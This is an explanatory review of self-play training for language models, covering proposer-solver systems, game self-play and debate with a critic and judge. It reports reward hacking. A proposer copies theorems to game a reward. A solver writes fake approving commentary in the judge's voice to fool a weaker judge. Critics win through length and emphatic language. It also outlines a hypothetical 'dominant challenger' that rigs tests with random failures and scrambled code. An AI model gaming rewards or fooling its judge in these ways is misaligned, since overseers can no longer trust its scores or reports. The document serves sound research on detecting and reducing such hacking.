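PasoDoble has the proposer write both the question and its answer key. The proposer is given a passage from a large collection of mathematical text so that it is better informed than the solver. The solver attempts each question six times, so the cutoff at 0.2 means that at least two attempts must match the key. The proposer also earns up to 0.2 for writing questions unlike its recent ones, and nothing if they are too similar.

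The cutoff removes many wrong answer keys. Judged against GPT-5 Mini's answers, the keys were right for 31% of the questions at or below the cutoff, 73% of those above it that some attempts failed, and 90% of those that every attempt passed. The solver trains only on the middle group, so about a quarter of the keys it trains on are wrong. Before filtering, the share of right keys rose from 50% to 59% over 200 steps, whereas in R-Zero it fell.

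However, the questions didn't become harder. Their average difficulty stayed around 2 on a five-level scale. Without the passages, the average started at 2.9 and declined to 2.7, perhaps because hard questions often fell below the cutoff and received no reward.

PasoDoble's gains lasted longer than R-Zero's but also levelled off. Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 45% to about 63% by step 120, then moved between 61% and 67%, peaking at step 360. Both models first had supervised training on 2,000 examples each, which the researchers had checked against GPT-5 Mini, so the method still used some outside supervision.

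One of PasoDoble's control runs used a coin flip instead of comparing the solver's answer with the key, though the solver still earned nothing for a badly formatted answer. This run averaged 32.2% over six benchmarks, compared with 38.3% for the real method and 24.6% before self-play. The keys matter, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but more than half of the gain came without them. This is another sign that Qwen models can improve under rewards that have little to do with correctness.

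Absolute Zero runs code to ensure that its answer keys are correct. A task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to infer one of the three from the other two. For example, when the solver must predict the output, the proposer writes the program and the input, and Python computes the answer. Tasks whose programs crash are invalid. A task can still be pointless even if its key is correct.

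Training on these tasks raised the average scores of three Qwen coding models by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, with the largest gain for the largest model. Skills learned on code carried over to mathematics, where two 7B models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes produced worrying reasoning during this training, and they call for work on safety.

### How much the difficulty reward adds

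A solver can improve just by practising on whatever tasks the proposer writes, so a fair test of the competition compares a proposer that learns from the difficulty reward with one that doesn't. Several of these papers ran that comparison, as did *CompassPlay* (2026), which retrained Absolute Zero's system with and without the proposer's reward. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| System and test | Before self-play | Proposer gets no reward | Proposer rewarded for difficulty |
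|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| PasoDoble, Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 24.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| PasoDoble, Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 41.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| Self-Questioning, multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-Questioning, linear equations | 44.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| Self-Questioning, programming | 32.0 | 34.3 | 39.1 |
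| Absolute Zero rerun, coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Absolute Zero rerun, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |

In seven of the nine rows, the solver made more than half of its gain without a reward for the proposer. The difficulty reward usually added one to five points, and in the last row it added nothing.

Some of these comparisons are more reliable than others. Chen and colleagues averaged three runs, but they report each run's best test score over 100 steps, which inflates all their figures. In the Absolute Zero rerun, the unrewarded proposer shares the solver's parameters, so it still changes during training, and that version ran only once.

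Wei and colleagues also found, for planted bugs, that a reward based only on whether the bug was valid worked almost as well as one that also depended on the solve rate. They suggest that a single noisy number per bug gives the proposer very little information about what made the bug hard.

In the same study, training a model only to repair valid bugs from earlier self-play runs worked less well than full self-play, in which the model keeps writing new bugs. The benefit seems to come largely from new tasks that change as the model does, and only partly from making the proposer compete.

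### A proposer that wins while the solver stops learning

In Self-play SWE-RL, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta both proposes and solves problems in real software repositories. As the proposer, it deletes code or reverts old changes, then weakens the tests so they no longer catch the damage. As the solver, it is given the removed tests and has to make them pass. Automatic checks confirm that the original code passes the tests, that the bug makes some of them fail, and that every changed file contributes to the bug.

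The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a model trained on the same repositories with human-curated problem descriptions and tests.

Despite these results, Wei and colleagues argue that such a game can go wrong if the proposer becomes too good at it. The proposer earns the most when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time, by the formula above (they estimate about 20% from a plot). A proposer that could hold the success rate there, whatever the solver did, would always earn its maximum reward.

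They call this the dominant challenger, and describe how one could get around successive rules:

1. If the proposer can write the tests, it writes one that passes at random 26% of the time.
2. If the tests must be deterministic, it computes a number from the text of the solver's code and uses it to decide whether the test passes. The same code always gets the same result, but each new attempt is effectively a fresh draw.
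3. If it can't change the tests, it puts the random failure into the program itself and scrambles the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it.

In the third case, the solver can't improve its chances but could make them worse, so it does best by leaving the code alone. Because some attempts pass and others fail, rewards still vary within each group. GRPO therefore keeps making full-sized updates, but they reinforce whatever the lucky attempts contained.

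The other possibility is a tunnel-vision challenger, which needs less freedom. It finds one setting that controls difficulty and keeps adjusting it. In multiplication problems, it could make the numbers longer. It could also chain unrelated tasks together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver succeeds at each link 70% of the time, a chain of four has a 24% success rate. When the solver improves to 90% per link, a chain of 13 lowers the rate to 25%. The challenger keeps earning close to its maximum reward, and the solver practises the same narrow skill until it can't improve.

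The argument depends on a difference from games such as chess and Go, where playing the game better is the whole aim. Here the aim is a useful solver, and nothing in the proposer's reward measures usefulness. More self-play could therefore make the result worse. The paper's mitigations amount to keeping self-play shallow:

- Base the tasks on large and varied real data, such as existing repositories or documents.
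- Don't let the proposer drift far from its original instructions. It can still learn to pass the validity checks and to judge difficulty roughly.
- Don't rely on self-play to improve communication with people unless current human language stays in the training. Two models that only need to understand each other could develop a more efficient private language.

No model in the study behaved like a dominant challenger, and Wei and colleagues note that even a very capable proposer might not find that strategy if it didn't understand its own situation. The problems did narrow in milder ways. When the researchers simply asked the model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less from them.

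### Checking that a task is sound

Later systems try to stop the proposer from earning reward for bad tasks. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies validity gates to open-ended tasks such as writing, planning and long answers. The proposer reads a document and writes a task about it. The solver never sees the document and has to find the information by searching. A frozen copy of the original model writes a list of criteria from the document and scores the solver's answer against them.

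The proposer earns a reward for difficulty only if the judge finds that the task names things clearly enough for the solver to look them up and that it is about the document. Without these checks, the proposer learned to write generic tasks unrelated to the source. The difficulty reward has the same shape as R-Zero's and is highest when the solver's average score is one half.

After three rounds, the average over eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.7 to 43.1 for Qwen3-8B, and from 30.7 to 38.5 for OLMo-3-7B. Training on about 9,000 existing prompts with the same judge gave 33.4, 41.5 and 39.0, respectively. Unlike in most of the results above, a frozen proposer stopped helping after the first round. Kwan and colleagues found that the judge struggled mainly with writing good criteria, and less with applying them. A gate stops only the failures it checks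 for, and a proposer can still learn to write bad tasks that a small frozen judge accepts.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) has the proposer act first and write the task afterwards. The proposer carries out a series of actions in a simulated household, a science environment or a set of apps, then describes the result as a task. The program saves the final state and checks whether the solver reaches it. The proposer has already reached that state, so at least one solution is known to exist. The proposer also marks intermediate steps, and a solver that fails the task gets partial credit for reaching them. A group in which every attempt fails can therefore still provide a training signal, whereas the difficulty reward can only help avoid such groups.

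A 30B model trained this way scored 59.7% on AppWorld, which tests the use of everyday apps. The best competing self-play method scored 51.9%, and training on human-written tasks scored 62.7%.

*J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge along with the proposer and the solver, again for open-ended tasks. A judge that learns could keep up with a solver that has become too good for a frozen judge to assess. But training the judge also removes a fixed reference point, so if the judge's mistakes change along with the solver's, nothing inside the training loop would reveal them.

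### Rewarding tasks that move the solver in a useful direction

Validity checks can't stop a challenger from setting too narrow a range of tasks, because each task is sound. *CompassPlay* instead bases the challenger's reward on an estimate of whether training on a task would help with a reference set of problems that people care about. It doesn't rely on solve rate alone because two tasks with the same solve rate can teach very different things.

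Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to task $x$, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient of its loss on the reference problems. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the task lowers the reference loss by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle g(x), g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

The inner product of the two gradients can be large just because $g(x)$ is long, so the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them. A task gets this reward only if some attempts at it succeed and others fail. The system recomputes the gradients as the solver learns, so the reward for a narrow type of task should fall once practising it no longer helps.

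The main test used Absolute Zero's coding tasks and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with three runs per method. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems. Average accuracy with the new reward was 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% with the difficulty reward.

The gain is about three and a half times its standard error on coding, but only about one and a half times on mathematics. *CompassPlay* describes mathematics as outside the training domain, but the reference problems steered the proposer toward it. The gradients also increase the computing time for a full run from 71 GPU-hours to 95. When each method had about 69 GPU-hours, the lead was one point on coding and less than one on mathematics.

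In a second experiment, the method produced a new form of reward hacking. The models worked on theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, with that proof serving as the reference, and wrote a new theorem. The easiest way to match the reference gradient was to repeat the theorem it saw. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies of the one in the prompt, many with only the names changed. Under the ordinary difficulty reward, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40.

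Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem's text differed from the old one's kept the copying rate below 0.5% from iteration 60 onward. With this correction, the solver proved as many of the 3,323 target theorems in 93 iterations as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 40% less computing time. By iteration 150 it had proved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward, so in these single runs the new reward made learning faster but hardly changed the final total.

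## Two-player games with fixed rules

In a game such as tic-tac-toe or poker, a short program can apply the rules and determine who won. A model can't persuade that program to report a false result, as it might persuade a judge, and nobody has to write answer keys. Training usually works by self-play, with one model on both sides. Researchers hope that playing also makes the model better at mathematics and other reasoning that the games don't involve.

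When two models solve the same problem separately, the rival's score is a baseline, and its effect on training cancels out on average. In a game, each move changes what the opponent can do next, so the result depends on both players' moves and the opponent's effect doesn't cancel.

### One hand of poker

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on three such games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game in which the players trade resources that each values differently. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king:

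1. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The third card stays hidden.
2. The opener either checks (bets nothing) or bets one more chip.
3. After a bet, the responder folds and gives up the pot, or calls by matching the bet. After a check, the responder can check too, or bet, and then the opener has to fold or call.
4. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose the opener holds the jack and bets. The jack always loses a comparison of cards, so this is a bluff. The responder holds the queen and can't tell whether it faces the jack or the king. Folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. If $p$ is the probability of the jack, calling is better when

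$$2p - 2(1-p) > -1$$

which means $p > 1/4$. An opener that bets every king and bluffs with one jack in three makes $p$ exactly 1/4, so the responder gains nothing by preferring either choice.

On each turn, the model reads the game state, writes out its reasoning and gives a move. The only reward comes at the end: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The training program subtracts a running average of past results for that game and seat, then assigns the difference to every move the player made. If the opener's average is +0.2 and the second player's is −0.2, a win for the opener gives each of its moves +0.8 and each of the loser's moves −0.8. A sensible bluff in a lost game therefore gets the same negative score as a foolish call, and training can distinguish them only by averaging over many games.

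Without the adjustment for each seat, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. The seats also became less equal as the model improved, with the opener's share of wins rising from 43% to 62% over 400 training steps.

### Adversarial Taboo

An earlier system used Adversarial Taboo, a word game from *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019). An attacker knows a secret word and, without saying it first, tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The defender has one chance to guess the word. In one sample game, the word was "momentum". The attacker asked what comes to mind about physics, then what property keeps a moving ball going in the same direction. The defender answered that it was momentum and lost.

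Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, decided the winner by searching the conversation for the target word, its plural and its other forms. Even this rule is arbitrary in some cases. When the word was "vaccine", a defender said "vaccination" and the game went on.

The method gave later moves more credit, with each move worth 0.8 times the next one. In a three-turn win, the winner's moves earn about 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. The published formula has an error in an exponent, so its rewards for this example add up to 0.83 instead of 1. Negative rewards made training unstable, so the model trained only on the winner's moves, which makes the method a weighted imitation of winners.

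Cheng and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate GPT-4 playing the adversarial game Taboo, which raised its average over eight tests of knowledge and reasoning from 49.2 to 50.2. Three rounds of self-play raised it to 52.6. The team also trained models on two guessing games without an adversary, 20 Questions and Guess My City. These models finished with lower scores, and the team concluded that competition helped, but the models had also started lower. From each model's own starting point, one round of self-play added 1.5 points with Taboo and 1.4 with 20 Questions, but lowered the score by 0.7 with Guess My City, which covers a much narrower range of topics.

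Each round of self-play also mixed in ordinary instruction-following data. Training the imitation model on that data alone raised its score to 51.2, so the first round of Taboo may have added only half a point.

### From games to mathematics

SPIRAL's gains were much larger. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics, and the games contained no benchmark problems. In the imitation runs, the model learned from 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself.

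| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Base's single-attempt accuracy rose from 73% to 78% on MATH-500, from 42% to 62% on AMC 2023 and from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain these gains, because three runs with different random seeds averaged 44.5 with a spread of only 0.5.

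The three base models, which had little or no training in following instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the DeepSeek model, which already had such training, gained 2.0 and 1.4. Part of the base models' gains may therefore come from general habits that almost any sensible training would teach, such as working step by step and finishing with a clear answer.

Liu and colleagues looked for more specific skills by having GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in games and in mathematics. By the end of training, the model went through cases one by one in 72% of the poker games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. This fits the idea that the model learned case analysis from games, but ordinary RL could produce the same pattern, and the labels don't show that case analysis caused the gain.

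Ordinary RL on about 12,000 mathematics problems with verified answers took Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0, slightly above the 44.5 it reached through self-play on games. Combining the two gave 46.5 when the games came first. When the games came last, the score was 48.1, about two points higher than with the mathematics problems alone.

### Fixed and improving opponents

To test whether the opponent has to improve, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against different opponents and measured the same eight-benchmark average:

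| Opponent in training | Average |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 34.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3, fixed | 29.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, fixed | 33.4 |
| Itself | 43.4 |

The model learned to beat Gemini. Its win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, but its reasoning scores ended slightly below where they began. The win rates are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that they rest on very few games. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model exploited a weakness in Gemini's play. Poker makes this easy, because a player can beat an opponent that folds too often by betting every time, without any calculation. Training collapsed when the opponent made random moves.

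Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, found something similar with Qwen3-4B. A model trained against a fixed tic-tac-toe expert scored 88 at that game when it moved first, while a model trained by self-play scored 75. But on Connect Four, which neither model had practised, the expert-trained model scored only 20 and the self-play model 31. The model trained against a poker expert did worse than the self-play model even at poker, and it scored zero on the other five games, which suggests that it had stopped making legal moves in them.

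Rewarding wins also works poorly in long games with many players. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player in games such as Werewolf, where a group tries to identify its hidden enemies by talking and voting. The other players were fixed models, and the reward was 1 if the trained player's side won. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. Rewarding a narrower skill worked better. When Qwen2.5-7B was rewarded for working out who was on which team in the game Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. The weak results from rewarding wins could come from the fixed opponents, the rare and noisy reward, or both.

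### Cooperative games help too

MARSHAL also tests whether the game has to be competitive. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen3-4B on each of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, and another on all three. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, give hints, and share one score.

They then tested the models on seven mathematics and knowledge benchmarks in three settings: alone, in a debate system, and in a cooperative system where models work on an answer together. The results in the SPIRAL row come from their own run of that method.

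| Trained on | Alone | Debate | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The model trained only on cooperation improved in all three settings, so competition isn't necessary for transfer. Yuan and colleagues also conclude that training helps more when it resembles the later task, with competitive games helping more in debate and Hanabi more in cooperation. The claim about debate has some support, but Hanabi only ties with poker in the cooperative system.

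Most of these gaps are too small to rank the games. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the seven-benchmark average by almost half a point. The mixed version leads in both multi-model settings, which is evidence for variety, but it isn't the best when the model works alone.

### Games written by a machine

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested variety on a larger scale. One language model writes the rules of a new game, and another turns them into code inside a template. The generated code can't change how the template assigns rewards or hides information. Automatic tests replay each game from the same random seed under different conditions. For example, they swap the opponent's hidden cards and check that the player still sees exactly the same text.

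A model from a different family then writes its own version from the same rules, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever disagree about the result. Starting from SPIRAL's three games, this process produced 26 new games and 336 variants in all. One negotiation game passed the early checks despite a flaw in its rules. No trade could benefit both sides, so sensible players never traded and every game was a draw. Li and colleagues added a test for such cases.

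The model first imitates Qwen3-32B's games, including its written reasoning, and then trains by playing against itself. With hundreds of variants, each one comes up only a few times in a run, so SPIRAL's running averages are unreliable. GameSmith instead subtracts a baseline that blends the results of other plays of the same variant in the current batch with a prediction from similar games. If the other four plays of a variant average +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the two get equal weight and the baseline is +0.3, so a win earns +0.7 (before a further adjustment for how good the player's position was at each move).

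These are average scores over 13 benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After self-play, SPIRAL's averages | After self-play, blended baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

Imitating the larger model produced more than four-fifths of the gain for every model, and self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. SPIRAL's much larger gains came from self-play on base models that hadn't first learned from a teacher. The two results are compatible if self-play mostly helps a model that hasn't yet learned to reason in some other way.

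The teacher's reasoning matters much more than its moves. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8. The same amount of text gave 60.8 when it came from the teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, and 60.6 when it came from the teacher's play on SPIRAL's three games. The new games' lead of about two points held for both Qwen models and GLM, but on Mistral the ordinary problems scored 5.8 points higher.

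Variety helps at this stage. With the number of games played held constant, the average rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. But this experiment tested imitation, in which the student's reward doesn't depend on beating anyone, so it isn't evidence that competition helps.

### What self-play changes in a model

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compares self-play with ordinary RL on verified answers and with supervised fine-tuning. It studies Absolute Zero, in which one model sets itself coding problems, so its findings apply to fixed-rule games only by analogy.

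Self-play improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, for small $k$. At large $k$ the untrained model did slightly better, though not by a statistically significant margin. Like ordinary RL, self-play therefore seems mostly to make a model more likely to give answers it could already reach, though ordinary RL tends to fall further behind the untrained model at large $k$.

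Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play can't give any probability to solutions the original model could never produce. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice the limit applies to solutions too rare to turn up during training.

The model's word choices became less varied during self-play, as they do in ordinary RL. Self-play left about 46% of the 7B model's parameters exactly unchanged, fewer than ordinary RL and more than supervised fine-tuning. The parameter comparison is weak evidence, because the public models it uses may differ in training length and settings as well as in method.

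SPIRAL's headline scores measure single-attempt accuracy, so they can't show whether training on games let the model solve new problems. The model might have doubled its AIME 2024 score just by solving the same problems more reliably. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts per AIME problem, so a simple test would be to count the problems each model solved at least once.

### Cycling and opponent pools

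Self-play can also make a model better at beating its latest opponent while it forgets how to beat earlier ones. Kuhn poker shows how:

1. The opener never bluffs, so the responder learns to fold every queen.
2. The responder folds every queen, so the opener learns to bluff with every jack.
3. The opener always bluffs, so the responder learns to call with every queen.
4. The responder always calls, so the opener learns never to bluff.

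Each change beats the habit before it, and after four changes both players are back where they started. Smaller training steps may not prevent this cycle. In simple zero-sum games, two players that each follow their own gradient typically circle the equilibrium without settling on it.

Testing a model against a recent version of itself, a common progress check, can't distinguish steady improvement from cycling through strategies. SPIRAL's model won 51% to 52% of its games against its version from 16 steps earlier, which either could produce. Its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash, which wasn't an opponent in training, is better evidence. That rate rose from 12.5% to 67%, although it measures progress against only one outside model. Cheng and colleagues had Taboo models from different training rounds play each other, and the defenders improved with each round. A fuller version of this check,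 also used in debate training, plays every saved version against every other.

Some strategies work only when a model plays a copy of itself. If the model never tries a certain attack, its copy never learns to defend against it, and neither is penalized for the gap. In a cooperative game, the copies can develop a private code. MARSHAL's Hanabi score comes from the model playing with itself, so the score alone can't distinguish a private code from real skill at giving hints. Pairing the model with a different one would distinguish them.

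The usual remedy for cycling is to keep a pool of the model's past versions and draw some opponents from it. If the pool still contains versions that always bluff, a model that goes back to folding every queen keeps losing chips to them. This is related to fictitious play, a method from the 1950s in which each player responds to the average of its opponent's past behaviour. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average behaviour then approaches an equilibrium, though the latest version of either player may still be predictable.

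OpenAI's Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, played most of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions. In SPIRAL and GameSmith, the model plays only against its current self. Adding older versions as opponents would take more memory and use some games on weak opponents, but the training program can favour the old versions that still win.

The players in a pool all descend from one model, so they can share a weakness that games among them don't reveal. DeepMind therefore also trained separate players for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system, solely to find weaknesses in the main players.

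## A critic rewarded for refuting a solver before a judge

A program can decide who won a hand of poker, but the reward for an essay or research plan usually comes from a judge, which a model can learn to fool. One proposed remedy is to add a rival critic that argues against the solver's answer. The judge reads both sides and gives a verdict, and the critic gains whatever the solver loses.

### The bet behind debate

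Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two copies of a strong model argue about a question before a judge that may be much weaker, and training rewards the copy that wins. The judge only needs to follow the dispute, not answer the question itself, because each debater earns reward for showing where the other went wrong.

Suppose a solver claims that 8,633 is a prime number, and the judge can't factor it. A critic that replies "89 × 97" lets the judge check the claim with one multiplication. If the number were prime, no critic could produce a pair of factors, so the honest side should win either way.

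Training by debate assumes that most disputes resemble this one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, state the assumption as "it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie". They recorded which side four models favoured on 145 moral and opinion questions, then had the models debate those questions. The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they favoured, which gives the assumption some support. But when the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage, and a critic may have the same advantage because it always speaks after the solver.

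Training also rewards a debater for winning the verdict, whether or not the verdict is correct. If a weak judge responds to length or emphatic language, the critic will learn to be long and emphatic. Zhou (2026) similarly argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that when judges have no reference answer, their verdict on an answer doesn't track whether it is correct. Some flaws are also buried so deep in a long argument that even a capable critic can't point to them.

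### Early attempts

In 2023, Anthropic worked on debates in which two copies of a model argued over a question with two possible answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this work did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. They then got the first positive result from training.

Researchers trained a version of Llama-3-8B to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

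They also trained a "consultant" that argued one side with no opponent, and found no such improvement. Before fine-tuning, the judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was defending a wrong answer half the time. Showing the judge two consultants' opposing cases side by side closed most of the gap with debate. Much of the benefit therefore came from the judge seeing both sides, and less from the debaters answering each other.

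The judge in this experiment could not see the story, so a debater could help the judge just by quoting it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a critic helps a judge that can see everything but is less able than the solver.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a test of that harder case. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics similar to AIME. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge model supplies the reward.) One model played both roles under different prompts:

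1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the solver's final answer is right. The program samples the judge eight times, and $r$ is the share of votes for the solver.
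4. The solver earns $r$ and the critic earns $1-r$.

If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The game is constant-sum, but the critic's effect doesn't cancel out, because the critic responds to what the solver wrote, as players respond to each other in poker.

The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. On its own it solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The solver started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker than the model it supervised. The experiment used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in a third arm, where the key supplied the reward.

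| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems (%) | Lower end of the 95% interval | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | 71.7 | 3 |
| Judge and critic | 74.7 | 73.7 | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3 | 75.9 | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, a gain of only two points. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes the figure overconfident. The four debate runs also differed in word limit or prompt, and the answer-key arm had only one run.

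The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key couldn't see the peak and so wouldn't know when to stop training. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of the run.

The solver with no critic had trained considerably more by any given step, which complicates this comparison. For stability, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the faster decline without a critic could therefore be due to faster learning. But slower training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. When Kenton and colleagues played solvers against slightly older and newer critics, both roles seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through, and the debate solver still hadn't picked up the worst habits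 that the solver with no critic showed late in training.

### Measuring how well the judge judges

Kenton and colleagues tracked reward hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the answer key:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{w - uv}{\sqrt{u(1-u)\,v(1-v)}}$$

Here $u$ is the share of answers the judge accepts, $v$ is the share that are correct, and $w$ is the share that are both correct and accepted. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0.

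Take 100 invented solutions, of which 70 are right:

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge works fairly well | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.75 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Solver fools the judge | 70 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.97 | 73% | 0.27 |
| Critic fools the judge | 35 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.37 | 63% | 0.41 |

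In the second row, the solver's reward rises by 0.22 even though it gets no more answers right. Plain accuracy understates how much worse the judge has become, because a judge that accepted every answer would still be right 70% of the time. MCC also falls in the third row, where the judge has become too harsh.

With no critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer.

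### The solver that wrote its own verdict

The transcripts show that when no critic answered it, the solver learned to add commentary in the voice of the judge or the absent critic, approving its own solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated the solver's steps.

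In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types from the top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, and answered $2^7 = 128$. It had assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first, but the secretary could have typed it before lunch or could type it later in the afternoon. The right answer is 704, but the judge accepted 128. Below its solution, the solver had written that the critic "can't find flaws" and that the judge would find the logic clean, then repeated that it was about to be rewarded.

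A trick like this works on any problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with some. That may explain why the gap in reward between training problems and unseen ones was much smaller with a judge than with the answer key. The solver was partly learning how to convince this judge, and that carried over easily to new problems.

Two simpler defences failed. When the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than before, so comparing answers, as Elo-Evolve does, does not prevent this by itself. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply.

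### What the critic learned

The critic sometimes worked as intended. In one problem, the solver had to minimize an expression in three positive numbers, and it answered with the smallest value that a certain equation seemed to allow. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that the equation has only one real solution at that value, while the problem needs three, so the expression could not reach it. The judge checked this and ruled against the solver.

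But the critic also learned to persuade without being right:

- Without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every prompt, because the judge favoured long answers. In an article with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these preliminary runs.
- With a limit, it learned to complain about ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real. This rarely won a majority of the votes but sometimes won a few.
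- At 150 words it turned more aggressive, with bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game.

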